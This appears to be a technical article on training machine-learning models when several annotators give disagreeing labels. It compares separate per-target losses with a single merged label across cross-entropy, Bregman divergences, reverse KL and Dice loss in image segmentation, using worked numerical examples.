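# Training on several imperfect targets: separate losses or one composite label

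## Two ways to train on several imperfect targets

In supervised machine learning, a computer program called a model learns from examples that each pair an input with a target, the output the model should give. Many training sets have several targets for one input, and these often disagree. For example, three doctors may outline the same tumour differently, or a hundred readers may split over whether one sentence follows from another. Developers can measure the model's error against each target and combine the errors, or merge the targets first and measure the error against the result. The two methods train exactly the same model under some measures of error but different models under others, in which case the choice can determine whether a minority opinion affects the model's predictions at all.

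### Targets, losses and gradient steps

*EL-MIATTs* (Yongquan Yang, 2026) distinguishes between a label and a target. A label is the meaning someone attaches to an input, such as "cat". A target is a form of that label that a computer can calculate with, such as a 1 in the column for cats and a 0 in every other column. In classification, converting a label to a target is so simple that most authors use the words interchangeably.

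A loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from a target. For a yes/no question, the model can output p, its probability that the answer is yes. The usual loss is then cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target's answer. If p is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the target is yes and 1.61 when the target is no, because the model gave "no" a probability of only 0.2.

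A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. A gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and training repeats this thousands or millions of times. Targets affect the model only through these slopes, so two losses with different values but the same slopes everywhere train the same model.

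A hard label names one class with full certainty. For a yes/no question, it is 0 or 1. A soft label gives each class a probability. A photograph might have a soft label of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, where the hard label would be 1, 0 and 0. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) point out the oddity that classifiers output a probability for every class, yet most training pipelines reduce the annotators' votes to a single class before training. Training then treats a photograph that split its annotators 60 to 40 the same as one on which they all agreed.

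### Where several targets come from

The best-studied source of imperfect targets is human annotators. Singh and colleagues use three datasets in which several people label each item. CIFAR-10H holds more than 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 small photographs, ChaosNLI has 100 annotators for each pair of sentences, and POPQUORN, a set of texts rated for politeness, has about seven per text. *Deep learning from the crowd: Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026), a paper on sorting galaxies by shape, lists reasons why such annotators differ, only some of which are errors in any ordinary sense: plain mistakes, faults in the labelling interface, vague categories, real ambiguity and items that are hard to make out.

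Other sources need no annotators. A laboratory can repeat a measurement, or run several diagnostic tests on one patient. A programmer can write rough rules, such as "an email with this phrase is spam", and use each rule's output as a label. Predictions from existing models can serve as targets for a new one. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, there may be several reward functions, such as one for helpfulness and another for safety. A reward is not strictly a target, because it scores an answer without prescribing one, but the designer still has to decide whether to combine the scores early or late.

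The source matters because merging cancels errors only if they are at least partly independent. Annotators who make random mistakes rarely make them on the same item, but models that learned from similar data often err on the same items. Reviewing a proposal to fuse an expert's labels with an AI model's, Vicente (2025) objected that a model that learned from the expert has probably picked up the expert's mistakes, and that fusing the two sets of labels can reinforce them.

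### The two designs

Let p be the model's prediction for one input, and let t_1 to t_N be the targets for that input. Each target t_n has a non-negative weight w_n, and the weights sum to 1. If there is no reason to trust one target more than another, every weight is 1/N.

Per-target training minimises the weighted sum of the separate losses:

w_1 · loss(p, t_1) + w_2 · loss(p, t_2) + … + w_N · loss(p, t_N)

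Composite-target training first applies a merging rule g to the targets and minimises one loss against the result:

loss(p, g(t_1, …, t_N))

The rule g may be the mean of the targets, their majority vote, or something more elaborate, such as an estimate of which answer is correct. In both designs, the training program sums the losses over all inputs.

Suppose three annotators answer a yes/no question with 1, 1 and 0. Per-target training with equal weights minimises the average of loss(p, 1), loss(p, 1) and loss(p, 0), so two terms push the prediction p up and one pushes it down. Composite-target training with a majority vote minimises loss(p, 1), which discards the third annotator's answer. If it uses the mean instead, it minimises loss(p, 2/3), which keeps the proportion of votes but not the record of who cast them.

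Whether separate losses and a composite label lead to the same prediction depends on the loss and on how the targets are merged. Suppose the three targets are 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is the absolute difference between the prediction p and the target. The average of the three separate losses is then (2 − p)/3, which is lowest at p = 1, the same prediction that training on the majority vote would give. Training on the mean target instead gives p = 2/3. With cross-entropy, averaging the losses and averaging the targets give the same objective, with its minimum at 2/3. With Dice loss, a measure of overlap common in image segmentation, the two objectives differ again.

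Both definitions assume a single prediction p for each input, but some related methods make several. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes an ensemble that trains one classifier per annotator and combines their outputs by majority vote after training. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, trained language encoders with a separate output layer for each annotator, and compared individual labels and soft labels with majority labels. Keeping the disagreement had more effect on which comments the predictions matched the annotators on than on the overall match, so an average score can easily miss the effect.

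### From patient records to a named pair of strategies

The problem is much older than deep learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) considered patient records in which different observers enter different answers to the same question. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true response is unknown. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a modern software package, applies their model and its extensions to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth. The *data coding models* chapter in the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, notes that the same model works if diagnostic tests replace the doctors.

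Crowdsourcing later made it cheap to buy many labels for one item, which raised the question of how to train on them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trace one answer to Sheng and colleagues, who in 2008 studied a strategy that turns each of an item's labels into a separate training example. This is per-target training, and it gives an item with ten labels ten times the weight of an item with one. A 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues sorted the methods into families. The galaxy paper lists four of them: merge the votes into one label, drop or down-weight items with low agreement, train on soft labels, or combine hard and soft labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which approaches the subject from voting theory, makes a simpler division between learning methods that accommodate disagreeing labels directly and aggregation steps that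 resolve them into a single training target.

The names for the two approaches are recent. Yang (2026), in *LAF-Based Evaluation and UTTL-Based Learning Strategies with MIATTs*, calls them "Per-target then Aggregate" and "Aggregate then Single Loss", and works out how each behaves under cross-entropy and Dice loss.

### A framework without a true target

Yang's comparison is part of a larger framework, which assumes that true labels do not exist. Most research on imperfect labels assumes that every input has a true label, which people have observed badly or not at all. Yang (2025) reviews the field in *Undefinable True Target Learning* and finds this more common assumption prevalent even in weakly supervised learning, which deals with missing, coarse and wrong labels. Some researchers who work with several annotators allow that a true label may not exist. In *Negative Ontology of True Target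 for Machine Learning*, Yang (2026) presents the assumption that it does not exist as a deliberate modelling choice rather than an empirical finding, and says practitioners may adopt it even where a true label seems to exist.

On this premise, Yang defines "multiple inaccurate true targets", or MIATTs. Let t* be the underlying target and SF(t*) the set of semantic facts that would fully describe it. Two or more targets are MIATTs if the facts in each form a proper subset of SF(t*) and the union of those facts also lies within SF(t*). Each target therefore describes only part of t*, and together they cover more than any one of them does.

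The definition refers to t*, which the premise says does not exist. Vicente made the same objection to a theorem in the 2025 manuscript, arguing that nothing can be a subset of a set that does not exist. In reply, the revised *Negative Ontology* states that t* is only a latent reference for stating the definition, and that no algorithm receives, queries or estimates it. This answers the worry that the method needs access to the truth, but it gives no way to check whether a given collection of targets meets the definition, because the check would require SF(t*).

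A further difficulty is that the definition excludes the running example. It requires each target's facts to be a subset of the true facts, so a target can be incomplete but never wrong. The votes 1, 1, 0 don't fit, because the answers 1 and 0 to the same question cannot both be true. The definition does suit outlines of an object that each miss a different part of it. Later in the strategies paper, Yang loosens it by letting the union contain some added noise. "Imperfect target" here covers targets that are wrong as well as targets that are incomplete.

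Reviewers of the 2025 manuscript had trouble identifying the problem it was meant to solve. In a published review, Jia (2025) wrote "I am confused about the problem setting", said the examples in the supplement had not helped, and asked how the labelling information differed from what ordinary and weakly supervised learning already use. Yang posted another version a week later. In January, Gutiérrez (2026) still could not see how the framework differed in operation from existing methods that model labels as probabilities or model the annotators, and asked how anyone would evaluate a model when no true target exists even in concept. Guowu Yang (2026), a reviewer at a different institution, was much friendlier and recommended publication after minor revisions, but also asked what computational advantage the premise offers.

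Whether a hidden true label, t*, exists seems to make no difference to the choice between the two designs. Both formulas take a prediction and some targets, and neither contains t*. A researcher who believes in a true label can use either one and will get the same gradients as Yang.

The premise does change how to judge the trained model. If the question behind the votes 1, 1, 0 has a true answer, the ideal prediction is that answer, either 0 or 1, and at least one annotator was wrong. Singh and colleagues hold that where annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their answers. The ideal prediction is then the share of yes answers in the whole population of annotators, which the three votes roughly estimate as 2/3. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also distinguish recovering a clean label from learning the annotators' distribution. Under Yang's premise, the model can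 be measured only against the imperfect targets. Yang applied the method to a network that outlines bicycle lanes in street photographs. The chosen model reached an overlap score of 1.0, but this was measured against a logical target built from the same imperfect targets. The score therefore shows how well the network learned those targets. It doesn't show how well the network finds bicycle lanes, which may not be a well-posed question under Yang's premise.

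### What "robust" and "consistent" mean

Yang's central claim about the two designs is that per-target training favours "robustness to diversity" and composite-target training favours "consistency and stability". This claim needs testing because the case for it is so far mathematical, and Yang lists classification, segmentation and reinforcement learning among the settings the work does not yet cover. The paper also does not define robustness or consistency, which both have several meanings in this literature.

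A statistical method is usually called robust if one bad data point cannot change the result much. Yang's own analysis of Dice loss implies that separate losses are less robust in this sense than a merged target. Yang describes the average of separate Dice scores as sensitive to outliers, because a single wrong target can dominate the update, and says that merging smooths such errors out. Separate losses are robust only in the different sense that they keep the signal from every target, including the unusual ones. They also let the designer add weights or discard extreme values afterwards, but any protection against outliers then comes from that added step.

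These two senses of robustness can conflict on a single item. If the 0 in the votes 1, 1, 0 was a misclick, a robust method should ignore it. But if it was the considered view of a third of the population, a method that ignores it is not robust to diversity in Yang's sense. We can't tell which is true from the votes alone.

Singh and colleagues use "improved robustness" to describe resistance to overfitting. With soft labels, their models trained for longer before the loss on held-out data began to rise. Statisticians may also call a method robust if it still works when its assumptions about how the labels arise are false, for instance when it treats all annotators as equally careful and they are not.

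"Consistency" in Yang's claim seems to mean that the model receives one coherent target per input, so its updates do not conflict. "Stability" is a similar idea and refers to gradients that vary less. Statistical consistency is different. A method is statistically consistent if the trained model converges to the best possible predictor as the data grow, and giving the model one target per input does not guarantee this. Suppose that every annotator independently answers yes with probability 2/3, and the model should predict that probability. The majority of three such annotators is yes in 20 cases out of 27. A flexible model trained on the majority labels with cross-entropy gets a single clear target for each item, but its prediction settles at 0.74 instead of 0.67, however many items it is trained on.

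## Losses for which the two ways are the same

Cross-entropy gives the same objective for averaged losses and averaged targets because of the way the target enters its formula.

### Cross-entropy

For a yes/no question with prediction p and target t, the cross-entropy is

loss(p, t) = −t · log p − (1 − t) · log(1 − p)

with natural logarithms. Collecting the terms that contain t gives

loss(p, t) = t · log((1 − p)/p) − log(1 − p)

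For any fixed p, the loss is linear in the target t, meaning that its graph is a straight line. The height of a straight line at the average of several points is the average of its heights at those points, so the loss at the mean target equals the mean of the separate losses.

With votes of 1, 1 and 0 and a prediction of p = 0.7, the separate losses are 0.357, 0.357 and 1.204, which average 0.639. The mean target is 2/3, and the loss against it is 2/3 × 0.357 + 1/3 × 1.204, which is also 0.639.

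Because the two objectives are equal at every p, their slopes are equal too. The slope of the loss with respect to p is (p − t)/(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.7 this is −1.43 for each yes and 3.33 for the no. The average of the three is 0.16, which is also the slope for the mean target of 2/3. The slope is positive, so a gradient step lowers p towards 2/3 in either design. Yang proves that the values and slopes are equal for two classes and extends the result to any number of classes. The loss is then minus the sum of t_k · log p_k over the classes k, which is again linear in the target.

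Equality at every p is stronger than having the same best prediction. Two training runs, one with each method, will take the same steps, apart from rounding errors, if they start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order. This holds even if the network is too small to fit the data or the developer stops training early.

### Squared error and the general identity

Squared error is not linear in the target, and its two values differ. For the same votes and p = 0.7, the separate errors are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.49, with an average of 0.223, while the squared distance from 0.7 to the mean target is only 0.001. The difference is 0.222, which is exactly the variance of the labels, 2/3 × 1/3. Writing m for the mean target, the identity is

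average of (p − t_n)² = (p − m)² + variance of the targets

The variance does not depend on p, so it has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Both designs therefore train the same model, though the loss is much larger in one.

Squared error belongs to a family of losses called Bregman divergences. Each member starts from a strictly convex function φ, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Draw the tangent to φ at the prediction p, and measure how far φ lies above that tangent at the target t:

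d(t, p) = φ(t) − φ(p) − φ′(p) · (t − p)

Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error, and φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(t || p). This divergence is the cross-entropy minus the target's entropy (a measure of how uncertain the target is).

Banerjee, Merugu and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*, asked which single point best represents a group of points. They proved that the answer is the mean for every choice of φ, and called it surprising that φ makes no difference. Applied to targets with weights w_n that sum to 1 and weighted mean m, the identity behind their proof is

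w_1 · d(t_1, p) + … + w_N · d(t_N, p) = d(m, p) + [w_1 · d(t_1, m) + … + w_N · d(t_N, m)]

The equation holds because the terms of d(t, p) that contain p, −φ(p) and −φ′(p) · (t − p), are both linear in t, so averaging them over the targets replaces t with m. The remaining term, φ(t), is not linear, but it does not contain p. The bracket on the right is the difference left over, called the Jensen gap. It equals the average loss minus the loss at the average target, and it depends only on how far apart the targets are.

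For KL divergence, the Jensen gap is the entropy of the mean target minus the mean entropy of the separate targets, a result derived in *Clustered KL-barycenter design for policy evaluation* (2025). Hard labels have no entropy, so for the votes 1, 1 and 0 the gap is the entropy of 2/3, or 0.637. For a prediction of p = 0.7, the average KL divergence is 0.639 and the divergence from the mean target is 0.003. On a plot of both training curves, the run with separate losses would show about 250 times the loss of the other, even if the two networks were identical. A fair comparison requires scoring both designs against the same held-out targets.

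The same argument applies to any other loss if, once its formula is expanded, every term containing both p and t is linear in t. Averaging the targets then changes the objective only by a constant. Squared error meets this condition because it expands to p² − 2pt + t², where the only mixed term is −2pt.

Banerjee and colleagues also report that, among smooth measures of distance, only Bregman divergences have the mean as the best representative of every group. For any smooth loss that is not a Bregman divergence, even after ignoring terms that depend only on the target, training on the mean of some sets of targets leads to a different prediction from training on them separately. The two ways can also lead to different predictions for the absolute difference, which is not smooth, because its best representative is the median.

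### Arithmetic and geometric means

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the correct merged target depends on its direction. Cross-entropy corresponds to forward KL, KL(t || p), where t is the target distribution and p is the model's. Reverse KL, KL(p || t), sums p_k · log(p_k/t_k) over the classes, so it weights each mismatch by the model's probability instead of the target's.

In reverse KL the target appears only inside a logarithm. Averaging logarithms amounts to taking the logarithm of a geometric mean, and the average loss becomes

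w_1 · KL(p || t_1) + … + w_N · KL(p || t_N) = KL(p || g) − log Z

Here g is the normalised geometric mean of the targets. Its probability for a class is the product of the targets' probabilities for that class, each raised to the power w_n, divided by Z, the sum of these products over all classes. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proves the case of two equally weighted targets.

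Suppose two targets give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric means are √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for yes and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for no. Dividing the first by their sum, 0.894, gives a merged target of 0.75 for yes, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.70. The calculation is easier with odds, because the geometric mean of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 is 3 to 1, which is again 0.75.

Separate reverse-KL losses are therefore still equivalent to a single loss on a composite target, provided the composite is 0.75. A developer who merges the targets to 0.70 and then applies reverse KL will train a different model. Any difference between that model and one trained on the separate losses would come from using the wrong mean, but could easily be mistaken for an effect of merging itself.

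This dependence on direction was known early in research on distillation, which trains one model on the predictions of others. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, note that the best single distribution is the arithmetic or the geometric mean, depending on the order of the arguments. But some of their image classifiers were specialists that lumped every class outside their specialty into one "dustbin" class. Because the classifiers' outputs then covered different classes, the best merged distribution had no general closed form, and Hinton and his coauthors had to find it by gradient descent for each image.

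The arithmetic and geometric means differ when one target disagrees with the others. As *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains, the arithmetic mean is large wherever any one target is large, while the geometric mean is large only where every target gives a non-negligible probability. If a target gives some class zero probability, reverse KL is infinite unless the model also gives that class zero, so a single target can rule out a class. With the hard labels 1, 1 and 0, at least one target rules out each class. The loss is then infinite for every prediction and no merged target exists, so reverse KL cannot handle conflicting hard labels until someone softens them.

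Some developers want this behaviour. *DemoPSD* (2026) trains a language model, the student, on a blend of a teacher's predictions and the student's own. It uses the geometric mean so that words to which the student gives very low probability receive little weight, even if the teacher gives them high probability. The paper's other reason is that the arithmetic mean of two distributions with different peaks can be a diffuse target that matches neither.

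A single target can force the geometric mean to zero only if it is exactly zero, and the probabilities a neural network outputs are normally above zero. Narang and colleagues consider two models fine-tuned from the same base model, one of which raises the probability of a word while the other leaves it unchanged. Both means keep part of the increase. If the base probability is 0.5 and the two targets are 0.9 and 0.5, the arithmetic mean is 1.4 times the base probability and the geometric mean is 1.5 times, so the geometric mean keeps more of the increase. A single low target has less effect in a larger group. If nine targets are 0.9 and a tenth is 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.78, close to the arithmetic mean of 0.81, but it would be zero if the tenth target were exactly zero.

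### Weights and unequal numbers of labels

The equality holds even with unequal weights, provided the same weights are used to build the composite label. The same proof applies. A common misreading is that the weights must be equal. Yang's text can lead readers to this view by stating that if each target's loss has its own weight, the weighted sum no longer equals the cross-entropy at the mean target. This is true if "the mean" is the unweighted mean, but that comparison changes the weights in only one of the two designs.

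For example, if the first annotator has a weight of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each, the weighted mean of their labels 1, 1 and 0 is 0.75. At p = 0.7, the weighted sum of the separate losses and the loss on the composite label 0.75 are both 0.568, whereas equal weights give 0.639. Yang suggests a reliability-weighted mean as a composite target in the discussion of Dice loss. Under cross-entropy, the loss on that target equals the weighted sum of the separate losses.

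The weights have to sum to 1. If they sum to some other total W, the separate losses add up to W times the loss at the weighted mean. For a single item, this only rescales the gradient. Across a dataset, it changes how much each item counts. This happens by accident whenever items have different numbers of labels and the program adds up the losses without dividing by the number of labels.

Suppose one photograph has ten labels, eight of them yes, and another has two labels, both no. A model that can tell the photographs apart will fit 0.8 and 0, however the photographs are weighted. A model that can't must give both the same prediction. That prediction will be 8/12, or 0.67, if training adds up all twelve losses, and 0.40, the mean of 0.8 and 0, if training uses one averaged label per photograph. The difference comes from how the photographs are weighted, and multiplying each photograph's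 averaged-label loss by its number of labels removes it. Neither weighting is always right, because ten labels carry more information than two, but a dataset may have ten labels for some items only because people argued about them.

Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022) used an undivided sum of this kind in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*. They trained language models to solve maths problems by writing short programs. They stored the different correct programs the model found for each problem and added up the losses on all of them. For any one problem, this has the same minimum as training on a composite target that spreads its probability equally over the stored programs, but problems with more stored programs count for more. Near-copies would gain weight in the same way, and in preliminary experiments performance fell greatly when the researchers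 kept trivial variants.

Dividing by the number of labels gives every item equal weight but can weight the sources unequally. *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2022), which trains on hand-written labelling rules, proves the equality for log loss and squared error. It divides each item's loss by the number of rules that voted on it. Sam and Kolter point out that if one rule abstains on half the items and another never abstains, the first contributes only a quarter of the total loss. (Without the division, it would contribute a third.) When they reweighted the rules to offset differences in coverage, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on three of five text datasets and fell on the other two, in one case from 81.8% to 75.0%.

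### What does break the equality

Under cross-entropy, averaging the losses and training on a single merged target lead to different models in these cases:

- The developer hardens the merged target to one class, as a majority vote does.
- The developer applies a threshold to the targets. With a cut-off of 0.5, the targets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 become 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67, but averaging first gives 0.43, which becomes 0.
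- The developer applies a temperature T to the targets, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature of 2 leaves the hard votes 1, 1 and 0 as they are, with a mean of 0.67, but turns an averaged target of 0.67 into 0.59.
- The developer combines the separate losses by something other than a fixed weighted average, such as their median or their maximum.

The equality also fails when a loss that is non-linear in the target, such as Dice loss, replaces cross-entropy. The exception is a loss whose non-linear part does not contain p, such as squared error.

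Label smoothing, the usual form of target smoothing, gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the targets are averaged. This is because it moves every target a fixed fraction of the way towards equal probabilities for all classes, which is a linear operation. Yang includes target smoothing among the operations whose order matters, but that doesn't hold for this form.

The two ways also differ, less obviously, when the losses apply to different versions of the prediction. Hinton and colleagues had two targets for each training example, the correct label and a soft label from a large model. They report that using the correct label to modify the soft one worked less well than taking a weighted average of two cross-entropy losses. The proof requires both losses to use the same p, but they computed the soft-label loss on predictions softened by a high temperature and the correct-label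 loss on predictions at a temperature of 1, so no weighted mean of the two targets could reproduce their objective.

### Comparing separate labels with averaged soft labels

Training one network on every annotator's label and another on the averaged soft labels, both with cross-entropy, gives the two networks the same objective. If each gradient step uses all the labels of its items, with matching weights, the two methods also compute the same gradients. A clear difference in accuracy between the networks would point to some other difference in training, perhaps in the learning rate or in how much each item counts.

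The two ways differ if the program uses one label at a time. It may draw a label at random for each item, or turn each label into a separate training example so that an item's labels end up in different steps. The average gradient is unchanged, but individual steps are noisier. For the votes 1, 1 and 0 and p = 0.7, the slope with respect to the network's raw output for "yes" is p − t, which is −0.3 if the program draws a yes and 0.7 if it draws the no. The soft label gives 0.03 every time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh calculate the variance this adds. Summed over the classes, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares, which is 4/9 for these votes and zero for an item on which everyone agrees.

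They then measured its effect by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10H. Some networks received the soft label for each photograph, and others received a single label, drawn afresh from the annotators' answers on each pass through the data. With the full set of answers, the two groups performed about equally well. On held-out photographs, cross-entropy against the annotators' answers was 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with sampled ones, and accuracy was 86.9% and 87.0%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

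The sampled labels had to be redrawn often. When the program kept each label for 50 passes before drawing another, the held-out loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. The equality holds for the average over many draws, and the program made only four draws in its 200 passes.

With fewer labels per photograph, sampling may have an advantage. The researchers simulated datasets with 5, 10, 25 and 50 labels per item and tried three ways of presenting one label at a time. All twelve combinations had a lower held-out loss than soft labels. With five labels, for example, the loss was 0.560 for random sampling and 0.586 for soft labels. No difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but with only five runs per setting, none could have been, even if every run had agreed. Sampling may help because an average of five votes is a poor estimate of what all the annotators think, and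 noisy training steps make it harder for the network to fit that estimate too closely.

The two kinds of training also ended at different parameters. The networks trained on single labels ended where the loss is flatter, meaning it rises more slowly as the parameters change. Their steepest curvature averaged 105, compared with 242 for the networks trained on soft labels. Randomness does not seem to be the main cause, because cycling through each item's votes in a fixed order gave equally flat results. The flat runs all used one hard label per item at each step. All these results come from one dataset and one network design, so the small advantage with few labels needs to be replicated elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

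*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) also describes training runs that sample a single annotator's label for each batch. The annotators gave probabilities, so even the individual labels were soft. Soft labels reduce the sampling noise but leave the average objective the same as for the merged labels. Hinton and colleagues had already noted that soft targets make the gradient vary much less between training examples, so a small model can often learn from far less data and at a much higher learning rate.

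## Overlap losses in image segmentation

Segmentation assigns a class, such as "tumour" or "not tumour", to every pixel of an image. The result is a mask, a grid that holds 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy weights every pixel equally, which is a problem for small objects. If a tumour covers 1% of a scan, a network that marks nothing is right about 99% of the pixels. Many developers therefore train on a measure of overlap. Overlap losses are not linear in the target, so merging several annotators' masks before training can produce a different model than keeping them separate.

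### The Dice score

The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two masks share divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. If an annotator marks 100 pixels, the network marks 80, and 60 of those pixels are in both masks, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. Pixels that neither one marks do not affect the score.

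Training by gradient descent requires a Dice formula that also accepts probabilities. Soft Dice replaces the shared area with the sum of p · t over all pixels, and each area with the sum of p or of t. A variant uses sums of p² and t² in the denominator. Squaring leaves 0s and 1s unchanged but makes a large difference for values in between. In both versions the loss is 1 minus the score. Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, call soft Dice standard practice in medical imaging and report that the squared variant is less common.

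### Yang's one-pixel analysis

Yang studies the squared variant for a single pixel:

Dice(p, t) = 2pt / (p² + t²)

For a fixed prediction p, the way this score bends as the target t changes depends on its second derivative:

4pt(t² − 3p²) / (p² + t²)³

The second derivative is negative while t is below √3 · p, or about 1.73p, so the curve is concave there. Above that point it is convex. If every target lies below √3 · p, concavity makes the score at the mean target at least as high as the average of the separate scores. The Jensen gap in the loss is then positive, or zero if the targets are equal. If the targets differ and all lie above √3 · p, the gap is negative.

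If the targets are 0.6 and 1, both lie below the switch at 1.39 when p = 0.8. The separate scores average 0.968 and the score at the mean target of 0.8 is 1, so the gap is 0.032. When p = 0.2, the switch is at 0.35 and both targets lie above it. The separate scores average 0.492 and the score at the mean target is 0.471, so the gap is −0.022. Unlike the gap for squared error, this gap changes with p, so it affects training.

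The slope of the score with respect to the prediction is

2t(t² − p²) / (p² + t²)²

Per-target training averages this expression over the targets, while composite-target training evaluates it once, at their mean. Yang argues that per-target training preserves strong corrections from unusual targets, and that merging the targets weakens those corrections but makes updates steadier.

Yang recommends per-target Dice if the annotators' reliability is unknown or uneven, if small or rare structures matter, or if the developer wants to see which target disagrees with the model. Composite-target Dice suits labels that are interchangeable noisy readings of the same thing, or a model whose output users will compare with averaged labels. Yang calls per-target Dice "the safer default" in most annotation settings.

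### One mark against any number of blanks

Annotators usually draw masks of 0s and 1s. When t = 0, the numerator of the one-pixel formula is zero, so the score and its slope are both zero for every prediction above zero. An annotator who leaves a pixel blank therefore has no influence on the prediction there.

Suppose one annotator marks a pixel and two do not, giving the labels 1, 0 and 0. The average of the separate scores is

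(1/3) · 2p / (1 + p²)

which keeps rising until p = 1. The score against the mean label of 1/3 peaks at p = 1/3. Per-target training therefore pushes the prediction to full certainty that the pixel belongs to the object, and composite-target training pushes it to the share of annotators who marked it. The result would be the same with 99 blanks against one mark. Giving the annotators different weights does not help either, because a weight changes the height of the curve and leaves its peak at 1, unless the weight of the annotator who marked the pixel is exactly zero.

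The slopes don't fit the explanation that merging dilutes the signals. At p = 0.1, the slope is 0.65 with separate scores and 4.60 with the mean label, so the lone mark's upward pull on the prediction is about seven times stronger after merging. At p = 0.7, the slopes have opposite signs, 0.15 with separate scores and −0.70 with the mean label.

Yang notes that when targets fall on both sides of the switch, the two scores have no general ordering. They do have one when the labels are 0 or 1 and disagree. If m is the mean label, the average score is 2pm/(p² + 1) and the score at the mean is 2pm/(p² + m²). The score at the mean is larger because m is below 1, so the Jensen gap is positive for every prediction p above zero.

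At p = 0 and t = 0 the formula is 0/0, and programs commonly add a small constant to the top and bottom, which makes the score there 1. For the labels 1, 0 and 0, a prediction of exactly zero would then score 2/3, better than the 1/3 available at p = 1. Training is unlikely to reach that solution, because with a constant of 0.00001 the two 0 labels outweigh the 1 only when p is already below about 0.03. From any higher value, the gradient leads to p = 1.

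Per-target Dice in this form therefore protects against missing something that only one annotator saw, but it is the worst choice available when the risk is a stray mark. Yang suggests pairing it with a trimmed average if outliers are likely, but a blank always has a loss of 1, the largest possible, so trimming the largest losses would remove the blanks first. Yang also suggests mixing the two designs, which works better here. For these labels, the best prediction under an equal mixture is 0.40, close to the composite's 0.33.

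### Dice over a whole image

Programs usually compute Dice once for a whole image. The denominator then contains total areas, so the value of marking one pixel depends on all the others. The one-pixel result therefore no longer holds in general and can reverse.

Suppose three annotators outline a lesion. All of them mark the same core of 10 pixels, and one also marks a rim of 60 pixels around it. Their areas are 70, 10 and 10. The mean mask is 1 in the core and 1/3 in the rim, with a total of 30. If the network predicts only the core, its separate Dice scores are 0.25, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.75. If it adds the rim, they become 1, 0.25 and 0.25, with an average of 0.50. Against the mean mask, the core alone scores 20/40, or 0.50, but the core and rim together score 60/100, or 0.60. A network flexible enough to produce any mask would learn the following:

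| Training | Core | Rim | Predicted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate soft Dice losses | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Soft Dice on the mean mask | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Cross-entropy, either design | 1 | 1/3 | 30 |

These values are for soft Dice without squared terms. Here, composite-target training agrees with the lone annotator, while per-target training agrees with the other two.

Now suppose that each annotator marks the core and a different third of the rim. The mean mask is the same as before, so composite-target training still predicts all 70 pixels. The separate masks now have 30 pixels each, and per-target training also predicts 70. In *On Image Segmentation With Noisy Labels*, Nordström, Söderberg and colleagues (2022) give the general rule that the two designs agree if every mask for an image has the same area. The denominator is then the same for every mask, and the loss depends on the target only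 through the numerator, which is linear in the target. They add that the designs nearly agree if the areas vary little, which is common in medical images because annotators tend to differ over the exact boundary. Merging the masks loses the record of which marks came from the same annotator, so the mean mask doesn't show whether one person saw a much larger lesion or three people drew slightly different edges.

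The one-pixel problem also occurs when some annotators leave the entire image blank. A blank mask has a Dice score of zero with any prediction that marks something, so it contributes no gradient in per-target training. If one annotator in three outlines a lesion and the others see none, the network learns the full outline. Training on the mean mask gives the same result, because soft Dice without squares is also highest for the full outline. With cross-entropy, the network would give those pixels a probability of 1/3.

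### Hard predictions and biased volumes

Soft Dice tends to fill in uncertain regions because of how each added pixel changes the score. Adding a pixel with mean label m to the predicted mask adds 2m to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score only if 2m exceeds the current score. The best prediction therefore marks every pixel whose mean label is above half of the best attainable score and leaves the rest blank.

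*Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (Nordström, Maki and colleagues, 2023) proves this for soft Dice on the mean mask. Although the loss accepts probabilities, the best prediction is 0 or 1 at every pixel except possibly those exactly at the cut-off. Experiments on nine organs and nine artificial problems confirmed the theory. The cut-off is half the best possible score, so it is never above 1/2, and it falls as the annotators disagree more. In the lesion example, the best score is 0.60 and the cut-off is 0.30, just low enough to include the rim. With a core of 100 pixels, the best score would be 0.91 and the cut-off 0.45, so the network would leave out the rim even though the same share of annotators had marked it.

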